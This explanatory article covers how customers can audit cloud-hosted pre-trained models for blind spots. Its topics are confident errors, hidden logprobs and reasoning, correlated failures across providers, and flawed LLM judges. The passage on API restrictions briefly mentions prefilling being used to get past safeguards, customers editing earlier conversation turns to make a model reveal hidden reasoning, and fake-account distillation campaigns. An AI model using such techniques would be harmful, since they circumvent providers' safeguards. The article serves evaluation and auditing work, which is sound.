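# Finding the Blind Spots of Pre-trained Models That Can Only Be Queried Through a Cloud Service

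## What a blind spot is and what a cloud service hides

Many organisations that use machine learning never train their own models. They use a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained, with little or no modification. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The customer is whoever builds on it, such as a shop that sorts product reviews or a clinic that screens photographs of skin, and the customer bears the consequences when the model errs. A pre-trained model can perform well on average and still fail on whole classes of input, with nothing in its output to indicate uncertainty. Since about 2011, researchers have worked on ways to find those classes using only the model's answers.

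The customer reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send inputs to another and receive outputs. Each API has one or more endpoints, named addresses that should each serve one particular model. To classify a photograph, the customer's program sends the image to an endpoint. The provider's computers run the model and return a label such as "cat", often with a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the label is to be correct. This takes a few lines of code and feels much like renting storage. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, studied programmers' questions on the forum Stack Overflow about image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. They found that the programmers had a shallow grasp of the underlying statistics; one, for example, could not tell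 what the returned "score" meant.

A customer in this position has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. The service hides four things in particular.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and only five openly released the weights of their flagship model. Without the weights, a customer cannot trace how the model produced an output or keep an unchanging copy of the model.

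Developers reveal even less about training data. On five questions about the data's size, languages, subject matter, outside access and replicability, the 13 companies averaged 15%, and eight of them disclosed nothing. This is the most damaging omission for anyone looking for blind spots. For example, a customer who could see that the data contained no night-time photographs would know where to look first.

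Test results are easier to get but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a customer cannot tell how much of a good score comes from questions the model was trained on. Even without any overlap, an average score on the provider's test set is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the customer's own inputs.

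Finally, a cloud service can hide the date of the last change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered versioned names for their models, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on sale was the one in the published evaluations. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. Providers can also change the filters or standing instructions around a model without changing its weights.

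### Errors with and without a warning

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) sorted a model's errors using two terms borrowed from the American politician Donald Rumsfeld. A wrong label returned with confidence c is a known unknown if c is at or below a threshold, usually written τ, and an unknown unknown if c is above it. Users can take the low confidence of a known unknown as a warning, but the score gives them no warning of an unknown unknown.

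The auditor chooses the confidence threshold τ, and the number of unknown unknowns depends on that choice. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) set τ at 0.65, which is low because the predicted label normally scores at least 0.5 when there are only two labels. An error at confidence 0.7 is an unknown unknown at that threshold, but would be a known unknown if τ were 0.9. They also searched only within one "critical class", the label that does the most harm when the model assigns it wrongly.

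*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses "unknown unknowns" in a second sense, to mean the aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out. These omissions are a source of errors, whereas Attenberg and colleagues use the term for the errors themselves. Their narrower sense suits an auditor better, because an auditor who has the correct answers can count errors.

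Most organisations that check a model's outputs send those with confidence scores below some cutoff to human reviewers and accept the rest. Errors are usually denser where confidence is low, so reviewers find more of them per hour. The same reasoning underlies much of active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label so that a model improves fastest. But a cutoff at τ lets through every unknown unknown by definition. Attenberg and colleagues complained that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". Worse, reviewers see a steady stream of corrected mistakes and may take it as proof that the system is under control.

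The share of errors made with high confidence varies from model to model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for false or unsupported statements. Most of the decision models made 10–30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so a firm that reviewed only the verdicts below 0.9 would have missed those errors. The two GPT-6 models in the comparison were clearly more overconfident.

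A more extreme case comes from a small language model that runs on Apple devices. It is not a cloud service, but outsiders can query it only through a public interface. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked it factual questions and had it state its confidence out of 100. Its average confidence was 98.8, and 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. The chance that a random right answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one was 0.47 (counting ties as half), slightly worse than a coin toss. They then trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 features visible to users, such as length and hedging words, but it reached only 0.55 on the same scale. No cutoff on a score like this would pick out the wrong answers for review.

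Some confident errors come to light by themselves in time. For example, a cardholder eventually complains about a fraudulent charge, and the bank learns that its model missed it. Attenberg and colleagues considered a different situation, in which a firm keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If the model passes a hateful page as harmless, the firm will usually never find out.

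Random checks work poorly when the serious error is rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the classifier misses one of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. The firm therefore pays people to read 20,000 pages and finds a single example of missed hate speech, which is far too little to reveal a pattern.

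### The white dog

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate a blind spot with a classifier that must tell cats from dogs. In its training photographs, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier could use several features, including nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and coat colour, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so training can produce a rule that uses only colour. If a customer then submits a photograph of a white dog, the classifier returns "cat" with high confidence.

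| Animal | In the training data? | Label under the colour rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | Yes | Dog | Right |
| White or brown cat | Yes | Cat | Right |
| White dog | No | Cat | Confidently wrong |
| Brown dog | No | Cat | Confidently wrong |
| Black cat | No | Dog | Confidently wrong |

The model is highly confident because it relies only on color, and the white dog's color exactly matches that of the white cats in the training data. The confidence score measures how clearly the model's rule applies to an image, not whether the rule is a good one.

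The table also shows why these errors cluster. Whatever makes the classifier fail on one white dog makes it fail on the next, so an auditor who finds one failure has good reason to test other white dogs. Because the shared cause is visible in the inputs, a person can describe the whole group as "white dogs". A customer can act on that description, for instance by sending all pale-coated animals to a human, but could do little with a list of misclassified files.

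Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a version of this with 25,000 photographs, half of them for training, and kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. As the first step of a search method, they grouped the test photographs that the classifier had labeled as cats with high confidence, putting those with similar features and scores together. One group was white chihuahuas, another was brown dogs, and a third was white cats, which had few errors. Across this and three collections of text, the errors were more concentrated than they would be by chance. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the groups, was 32–37% lower than when the same inputs were shuffled among groups of the same sizes.

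Some of that concentration was built in, since the experimenters had cut a coherent group out of the training data in three of the four collections. Less staged settings provide similar evidence. When Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that would fool two working classifiers, the resulting errors looked like coherent areas that the models had missed, not stray oddities. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) reports that unknown unknowns were also a serious problem across six courses for two models that predict which students will succeed in online and partly online courses.

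Not every confident error belongs to a cluster, however. Suppose a model labels 10,000 inputs with a confidence of 0.95 each and gets 500 of them wrong. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 95%, wherever the errors fall. If the 500 errors are scattered at random, they are unknown unknowns and there is little more to learn about them. If they all fall among 600 inputs that share a description, the model is wrong 83% of the time on that group and never wrong elsewhere.

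The second case is a blind spot, a describable region of inputs in which a model systematically makes confident errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define it more broadly as any set of images, united by a concept that a person can understand, on which the model performs significantly worse than on the rest, whatever its confidence. They mention models for diagnosing skin cancer that came to rely on the ink marks some dermatologists draw around a lesion, and so performed differently on images with and without the marks. Under either definition, a blind spot includes every input that fits the description, even those the model gets right. Plumb and colleagues warn that if a model is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people, someone who collected only the 10% it gets wrong could conclude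 that it fails on all of them.

To describe a region, the auditor must also be able to see the property that defines it. Lakkaraju and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method, noting that no search can do better than blind guessing if the available features don't distinguish the failing inputs from the rest. An auditor can easily see coat colour in a photograph but may not be able to tell which make of scanner produced a medical image, so a blind spot tied to the scanner could look random.

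### Where blind spots come from

The white dog example illustrates a gap in the training data. Whoever collected the photographs left out a kind of animal, and nothing in training favored a better rule.

A second cause is that the customer's data may differ from the provider's, even if the provider collected its data carefully. Lakkaraju and colleagues reproduced this by training a classifier to distinguish favourable from unfavourable opinions in Amazon reviews of electronics, then testing it on reviews of books. The data can also differ by time or place, as when a model trained on last year's inputs is used on this year's, or a model trained on one country's inputs is used in another. Customers are better placed to suspect this cause than any other, since they at least know their own data.

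The third is what Lakkaraju and colleagues call "a subtle shift in task definition". Suppose a provider trained a filter to catch insults aimed at individuals, but a customer wants to catch contempt for groups. Most offensive pages meet both definitions, so the filter seems to work. But it labels pages that meet only the customer's definition "harmless" with full confidence, which is correct under the provider's definition.

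Blind spots have other causes too, such as a classifier too simple for its task, and Dietterich gives a general reason to expect that some will always remain, which is that nobody can list every condition that matters. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. A model of everything would also be impractical, because a more complex model needs more data to train. Even knowing exactly what the training data lacks may mislead an auditor. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, removed all black cats from a training set of cats and dogs. An auditor who knew this would have looked for black cats, but the first five confident errors that one search method returned were mostly striped tabbies near a cage.

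Bansal and Weld called the search for such errors "especially timely" because pre-trained, and therefore opaque, models were growing in popularity, and gave Microsoft Cognitive Services as their example. They reasoned that customers would apply these services to data that differed from the provider's and get unexpected results. Like Lakkaraju and colleagues, however, they trained their own classifiers and treated them as black boxes instead of testing a commercial service. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about search methods, not about how often the services of 2018 failed.

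With today's general language models, the problem extends beyond wrong labels to wrong answers. Models that can run commands or send messages for the customer can also take wrong actions. The examples in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) include invented court citations and a finding that leading models produced false or unsupported content, with high confidence, in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks.

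## Why the problem has become more pressing

When Bansal and Weld wrote in 2018, services such as Microsoft Cognitive Services did narrow jobs like labelling a photograph. Businesses now rent general language models for much broader work, often through APIs that return less information about each answer. Several large developers also score lower for openness than they did in 2024, and researchers have found that models from different companies often fail on the same inputs. These changes suggest that blind spots are now harder to find and more harmful to miss, but that is an inference from measurements of disclosure and shared errors, which don't directly show whether blind spots have become more common.

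### Dependence on rented models

Wan and colleagues, citing Microsoft, report that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, faster than any earlier technology. According to a chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), US investment in AI was $285.88 billion in 2025. Both figures show growth, but neither measures how many businesses build on somebody else's model. Providers could supply better figures but mostly don't. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. The companies averaged 29% on seven questions about impact, which cover the main products built on the model and who uses them. We can safely infer that dependence has grown, but outsiders cannot tell how many products use any one model.

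Businesses that want the strongest models usually have to rent them. In that study, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all closed, so customers could not download the weights. Mozilla, a browser maker that campaigns for open-source AI, similarly found in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index on 1 September 2026 were all closed.

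The same model can also reach customers through several sellers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on its own API and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the same day, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Two firms that buy from different clouds may therefore be running the same model, even if they think they have different suppliers.

### What current APIs return

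The image and text services of 2017 typically returned a label and a confidence score. A language model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log probability, or logprob. Suppose a customer tells a model to answer only "hateful" or "harmless", and it returns "harmless" as a single token with a logprob of −0.05. The model assigned that answer a probability of e^−0.05, or about 95%, which the customer can treat as a confidence score and compare with the threshold τ.

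Many current APIs no longer provide logprobs, which can serve as confidence scores for a model's output. The UK AI Security Institute, which maintains the model-testing program Inspect, documents which settings each provider's API accepts. According to its document *Reasoning*, as of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject all requests for logprobs. They also reject temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Some of OpenAI's other recent models, such as GPT-6 Sol, reject both settings while reasoning but accept them when the customer turns reasoning off. The customer then gets confidence scores from a mode their product may not use, where the model may make different mistakes.

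The other large providers differ in what they offer. According to a 2026 article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Google returns logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic has never returned any. In August 2026 Anthropic also removed temperature and two related settings from the main functions of its Python library, which many customers use to call its models. Without logprobs, a customer can ask the model to state its confidence, but Pandey and colleagues learned almost nothing from doing this with the small Apple model. The customer can also repeat a question many times and count how often the answers agree, but that multiplies the cost.

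Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is not a complete record of what determined the output, but it could help an auditor a great deal. If a model called a white dog a cat and its reasoning mentioned only the coat, the auditor would know which photographs to try next. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), customers could read all of the model's reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, says that users of Claude 4 models get a summary and must contact their account team for the full text.

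By November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returned the original text of a model's reasoning, according to *Thinking*, a page of the company's documentation. A different model writes a summary, which the API omits on newer models unless the customer requests it. Several of these models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the original text. It offers summaries on request, but customers may first have to verify their organisation, according to its page *Reasoning models*. Customers still pay for the hidden reasoning, which made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in one example on that page.

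Providers have also withdrawn prefilling, which let customers write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Anthropic's 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing a format. An auditor could use it to make every answer begin with a label, so that thousands of answers were easy to compare. Anthropic ended support for prefilling with its Claude 4.6 models, according to O'Reilly, and newer models return an error if a customer tries it. Customers can still ask for a fixed format in other ways, so this loss matters less to an auditor than the loss of logprobs.

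The main reason providers give is copying. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. It adds that a copy can gain dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, without the original's safeguards. Some customers had made Claude print its hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. On its newest models, Anthropic's API therefore rejects a conversation if the customer has changed anything before a block of reasoning, unless they agree to drop the block. This also prevents a useful test in which an auditor changes one earlier message and keeps the reasoning fixed to see whether the answer changes.

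The O'Reilly article extends the argument to logprobs, which give a copier more information per answer than the text alone. It concedes that attackers can use prefilling to get around a model's safeguards, but it calls the restrictions a policy choice rather than a technical necessity and argues that providers could offer a more advanced API and screen requests for abuse. Preventing copying still conflicts with allowing audits, because auditors and copiers want much the same thing, namely many queries with as much information as possible from each.

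### What developers disclose

A customer who learns less from each answer needs documentation more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the figures on hidden training data above, is the main attempt to measure how much developers publish. It has 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two members of the research team score each answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the initial scores. The company can then respond.

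The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The drop doesn't mean that companies withdrew almost a third of what they had published, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, changed 36 and kept nine. They also made some questions stricter. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The set of companies also changed, and the four scored for the first time included xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each.

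Other evidence suggests that some of the decline is real. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, including OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37), while IBM and Writer gained. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though none of those figures would help anyone find a blind spot.

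The five open developers in the index, which release their models' weights, averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the eight closed ones. On the five questions about training data properties, open developers scored 32% and closed ones 5%. But IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66, account for most of the open developers' lead in the overall average. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far more prominent, averaged 30. A customer who picks a well-known open model gets its weights but may learn less from its documentation than from a typical closed model's.

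The index also covers whether developers disclose which other models theirs are derived from, and only seven of the 13 do. Customers therefore often can't tell whether two suppliers' models share an ancestor and have inherited the same blind spot.

### Failures that products share

If a hundred firms build products on the same cloud model, its blind spots are present in all of those products, although each firm's own instructions and filters can hide a blind spot or make it worse. Experiments are needed to determine whether a customer could avoid these blind spots by switching to another provider, or catch the errors by consulting a second model.

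*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It covered three tasks, with three services for each, and used 11 standard datasets. It measured how often all three services for a task got the same input wrong, which it calls systemic failure. If the services erred independently, that rate would be the product of their three error rates. On a set of spoken digits, for example, the error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%, so all three services should have failed together on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. The table gives the same comparison for six of the datasets.

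| Task and dataset | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Opinions in text (SHOP) | 7.8% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Opinions in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

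The observed rate was often about half the error rate of the best service. In those cases, a customer who bought the best service and knew exactly when to switch to a rival would still have faced about half of the best service's errors.

Some inputs may be hard to classify. Toups and colleagues found that joint failures on FER+ were more common where human labellers disagreed about the face, but they also occurred on images that nearly all the labellers agreed on. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the inputs were some 3.5 times harder than average. The researchers suspected that shared training data and components also played a part, but knew too little about the services to test this.

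Models can also fail together on a group that a person can describe. In the same study, two models judged from 656 photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. On the darkest skin tones, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On the lightest, both were wrong slightly less often than independence would predict. Two dermatologists shared even more errors than the models did, but their overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. A clinic that used one model to check the other would therefore have had the least protection for patients with the darkest skin.

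Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both erred, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

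Comparing models with random guessing overstates how much their errors overlap, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the overlap, especially for accurate models, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Even so, the overlap could matter in practice. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

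A second model is also a weaker check than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models had error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, that would rise to about 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

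Choosing a checker from another company's family of models helped very little. In one comparison, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method, that rate rose slightly. These comparisons relied on reading the models' internal activity, which customers of a closed service cannot do, so they are only indirect evidence about using one model to check another's text.

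Adding more models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set. This suggests that the nine models share a blind spot.

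### What pulls the other way

Models make fewer mistakes than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025. Fewer mistakes mean less harm if customers use the models for the same things as before. But as mistakes become rarer, random checks, which already work poorly for rare errors, find even fewer of those that remain.

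Progress is also uneven. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial services from 2020 to 2022 and looked at which errors disappeared when a service improved. Inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. On the WAIMAI reviews, Amazon's service cut its error rate by 2.5 percentage points in a year. Among the reviews that both rivals got wrong, it corrected 78 but began to fail on 78 others. These were older, narrower services, so we can only infer that today's language models improve in the same uneven way.

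Open-weight models avoid many of the restrictions. A customer who runs one on their own computers can read every logprob and all of the reasoning, prefill answers, and keep a copy that no provider can change without notice. The gap in quality between open and closed models has become small. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and cited an average lag of about four months. However, none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with a full account of the training data. A firm that rents an open model from a hosting company must also use an API again, and sees only what that company chooses to return. Owning the weights doesn't by itself reveal where a model fails, although researchers disagree about how much inside access adds to an audit.

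Queries have become much cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10,000 questions that cost $3,000 one year would cost about $230 the next.

An auditor may not benefit fully from the fall in prices, because much of it comes from newer models that do the same work for less. An audit has to query the model the customer uses, and that model's price may not fall. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the same basic price as the model it replaced, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each of 10,000 questions used as many tokens as OpenAI's example above, the run would cost about $600, including $512 for hidden reasoning.

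Even when queries are cheap, the auditor still has to find out which answers are wrong. If a person charges 10 cents to check each answer, 10,000 checks cost $1,000. Checking with another model would cost less, but that model would tend to miss errors that both models make.

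## Planning the search: inputs, correct answers, confidence and budget

Before sending the first query, an auditor has to decide which error to look for, which inputs to try, who will judge whether an answer is right, and what to use as a confidence score if the API doesn't return one. These choices largely determine what the search costs, and a bad one can make a blind spot impossible to find no matter how many queries the auditor sends.

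### The error that matters most

One of the two kinds of error a two-label classifier can make usually does more harm than the other. The firm that keeps advertisements off hateful pages loses a little advertising space if it flags a harmless page, but it can damage a client's brand if it passes a hateful one. "Harmless" is therefore the critical class, and the auditor looks only at inputs that the model labelled harmless with a confidence above τ. Without such a limit, people tend to submit the errors that are easiest to find. Attenberg and colleagues at first paid for errors of either kind, and mostly received harmless pages that the model had flagged.

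*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* gives the example of a model that predicts which students will fail a mathematics course, so that staff can help them. Most of the students in its training data already knew the subject well, and for them, spending little time on the course videos was a sign of success. The model therefore confidently predicts that a struggling student who barely watches the videos will pass, so nobody steps in and the student fails. The critical class here is "will pass" because, as with "harmless", nobody looks further after that prediction.

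Lakkaraju and colleagues give each label the auditor buys a score of 1 if it reveals an unknown unknown and 0 if it doesn't, minus γ times the label's cost. The auditor's goal is the highest total score from a fixed number of labels. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 0, the total is the number of unknown unknowns found.

A language model that writes free text has no critical class, so the auditor has to define the worst error with a yes-or-no question about each answer. A shop might ask, "Does this promise a refund that our policy doesn't allow?"

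### The pool of inputs

The query pool should come from the customer's own traffic where possible. Many blind spots arise because the customer's inputs differ from the training data, and a public benchmark may not contain those inputs. A random sample of traffic also contains each type of input in roughly the proportion seen in actual use, so the sample's error rate estimates the error rate in use. If 2% of a shop's reviews are in Spanish, about 2% of the sample will be too.

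A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions in training. To avoid this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 new questions for *ConfidenceBench* and kept them private. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, repeated its main analysis on 414 of its 568 questions, leaving out those whose outcomes the models might already have known.

The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and found that a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. Ding also shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, and the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, fell from 50% to 29%, although some of that drop could be chance with so few questions. A customer whose product never offers four options learns little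 from errors that depend on the order of the options.

Traffic contains only what users have already sent. A new product has no logs, and an existing one has none from a country it has yet to enter. In either case, the auditor has to borrow similar inputs or invent them. Whatever the source, it is wise to set aside part of the pool as a holdout set before the search begins, because a pattern noticed in a handful of errors needs to be checked on inputs that weren't used to find it.

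### Who supplies the correct answers

Some answers can be checked without a person. One ConfidenceBench question is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round to the nearest integer. A line of code gives the answer, 85. Programs can also run generated code against tests or compare a quoted price with a price list. Sometimes later records provide the correct answer, as final grades did for the student models. The main danger is that a program can mark an answer wrong only because it is badly formatted. Ding's analysis of competition mathematics counted every unreadable answer as incorrect, and many of the apparent confident errors it found were unreadable answers.

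Most judgements about language need a person, and people disagree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that individual raters exactly matched the rounded average of their colleagues' ratings only 51–73% of the time on six collections of graded ratings, covering essays, dialogues and long answers. Agreement was much higher in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where two people marked answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect using the official answers and relevant documents. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that an auditor gets more consistent labels by asking a yes-or-no question and supplying the reference material.

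A language model can also act as the judge, and it costs far less than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch had three of the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek make 5,003 judgments each, which cost about $2, $20 and $4 respectively. At 10 cents a label, human judges would have cost about $500.

The verdicts are cheap but often wrong. Those three judges agreed with the human labels 70–80% of the time on two collections with yes-or-no criteria, one of chemistry answers and one of chatbot replies about health. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* differed from the majority of 100 people on 28–36% of items, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A judge can also be consistent but wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

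Whether a judge tends to pass wrong answers or reject right ones matters as much as how often it errs. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough. An auditor could accept the answers that such a judge passes and pay people to check only the ones it rejects.

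Judges may be weakest on the errors an auditor most wants to find. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven collections and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often the judges gave that answer to comparable items. An auditor who had used one of these models as the oracle for Jev would have missed nearly all of these errors. Not all of the errors were clear-cut, however, because in the collections with several raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items.

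Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they graded models against another model's answers. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

If the auditor only wants an overall accuracy figure, there is a correction. Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

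p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With this judge, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%.

The auditor still needs human labels to estimate q₁ and q₀. Suppose human labels for 100 right and 100 wrong answers give estimates of 0.9 for q₁ and 0.7 for q₀, and the judge accepts 84% of an unlimited number of other answers. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy still runs from about 82% to 100%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed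 by more than half.

The correction is riskier when the auditor compares groups of inputs, because it assumes that the judge errs at the same rates in each. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a comparison of two versions of a product, using a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If the judge still accepts 90% of the old version's right answers but only 87% of the new version's, a real improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test cases doesn't correct the error. The same error could occur when an auditor compares two slices of traffic. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews judging across languages and includes a study in which model judges were worse than people at cultural common sense and ambiguity. With such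 a judge, an auditor could miss a blind spot for reviews from another country, or report one that doesn't exist.

### What random sampling costs

With a pool and an oracle in place, the simplest plan is to label randomly chosen inputs. This gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but finding rare errors this way takes many labels. In the earlier hate-speech example, reviewers had to read 20,000 random pages to find one miss. If they read only pages that the model labelled harmless, they would avoid the 1,000 or so false alarms but still have to read about 19,000 pages for each miss.

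They could also be unlucky. If each random test reveals a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 20,000 random pages, this comes to only 63%. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance and their cost at 10 cents a label.

| Share of inputs that fail | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
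| 10% | 29 | $3 |
| 1.2% | 249 | $25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $300 |
| 0.005% (missed hate speech) | about 59,900 | $5,990 |

Attenberg and colleagues note that a page often needs more than one label for good quality, which could double or triple these costs.

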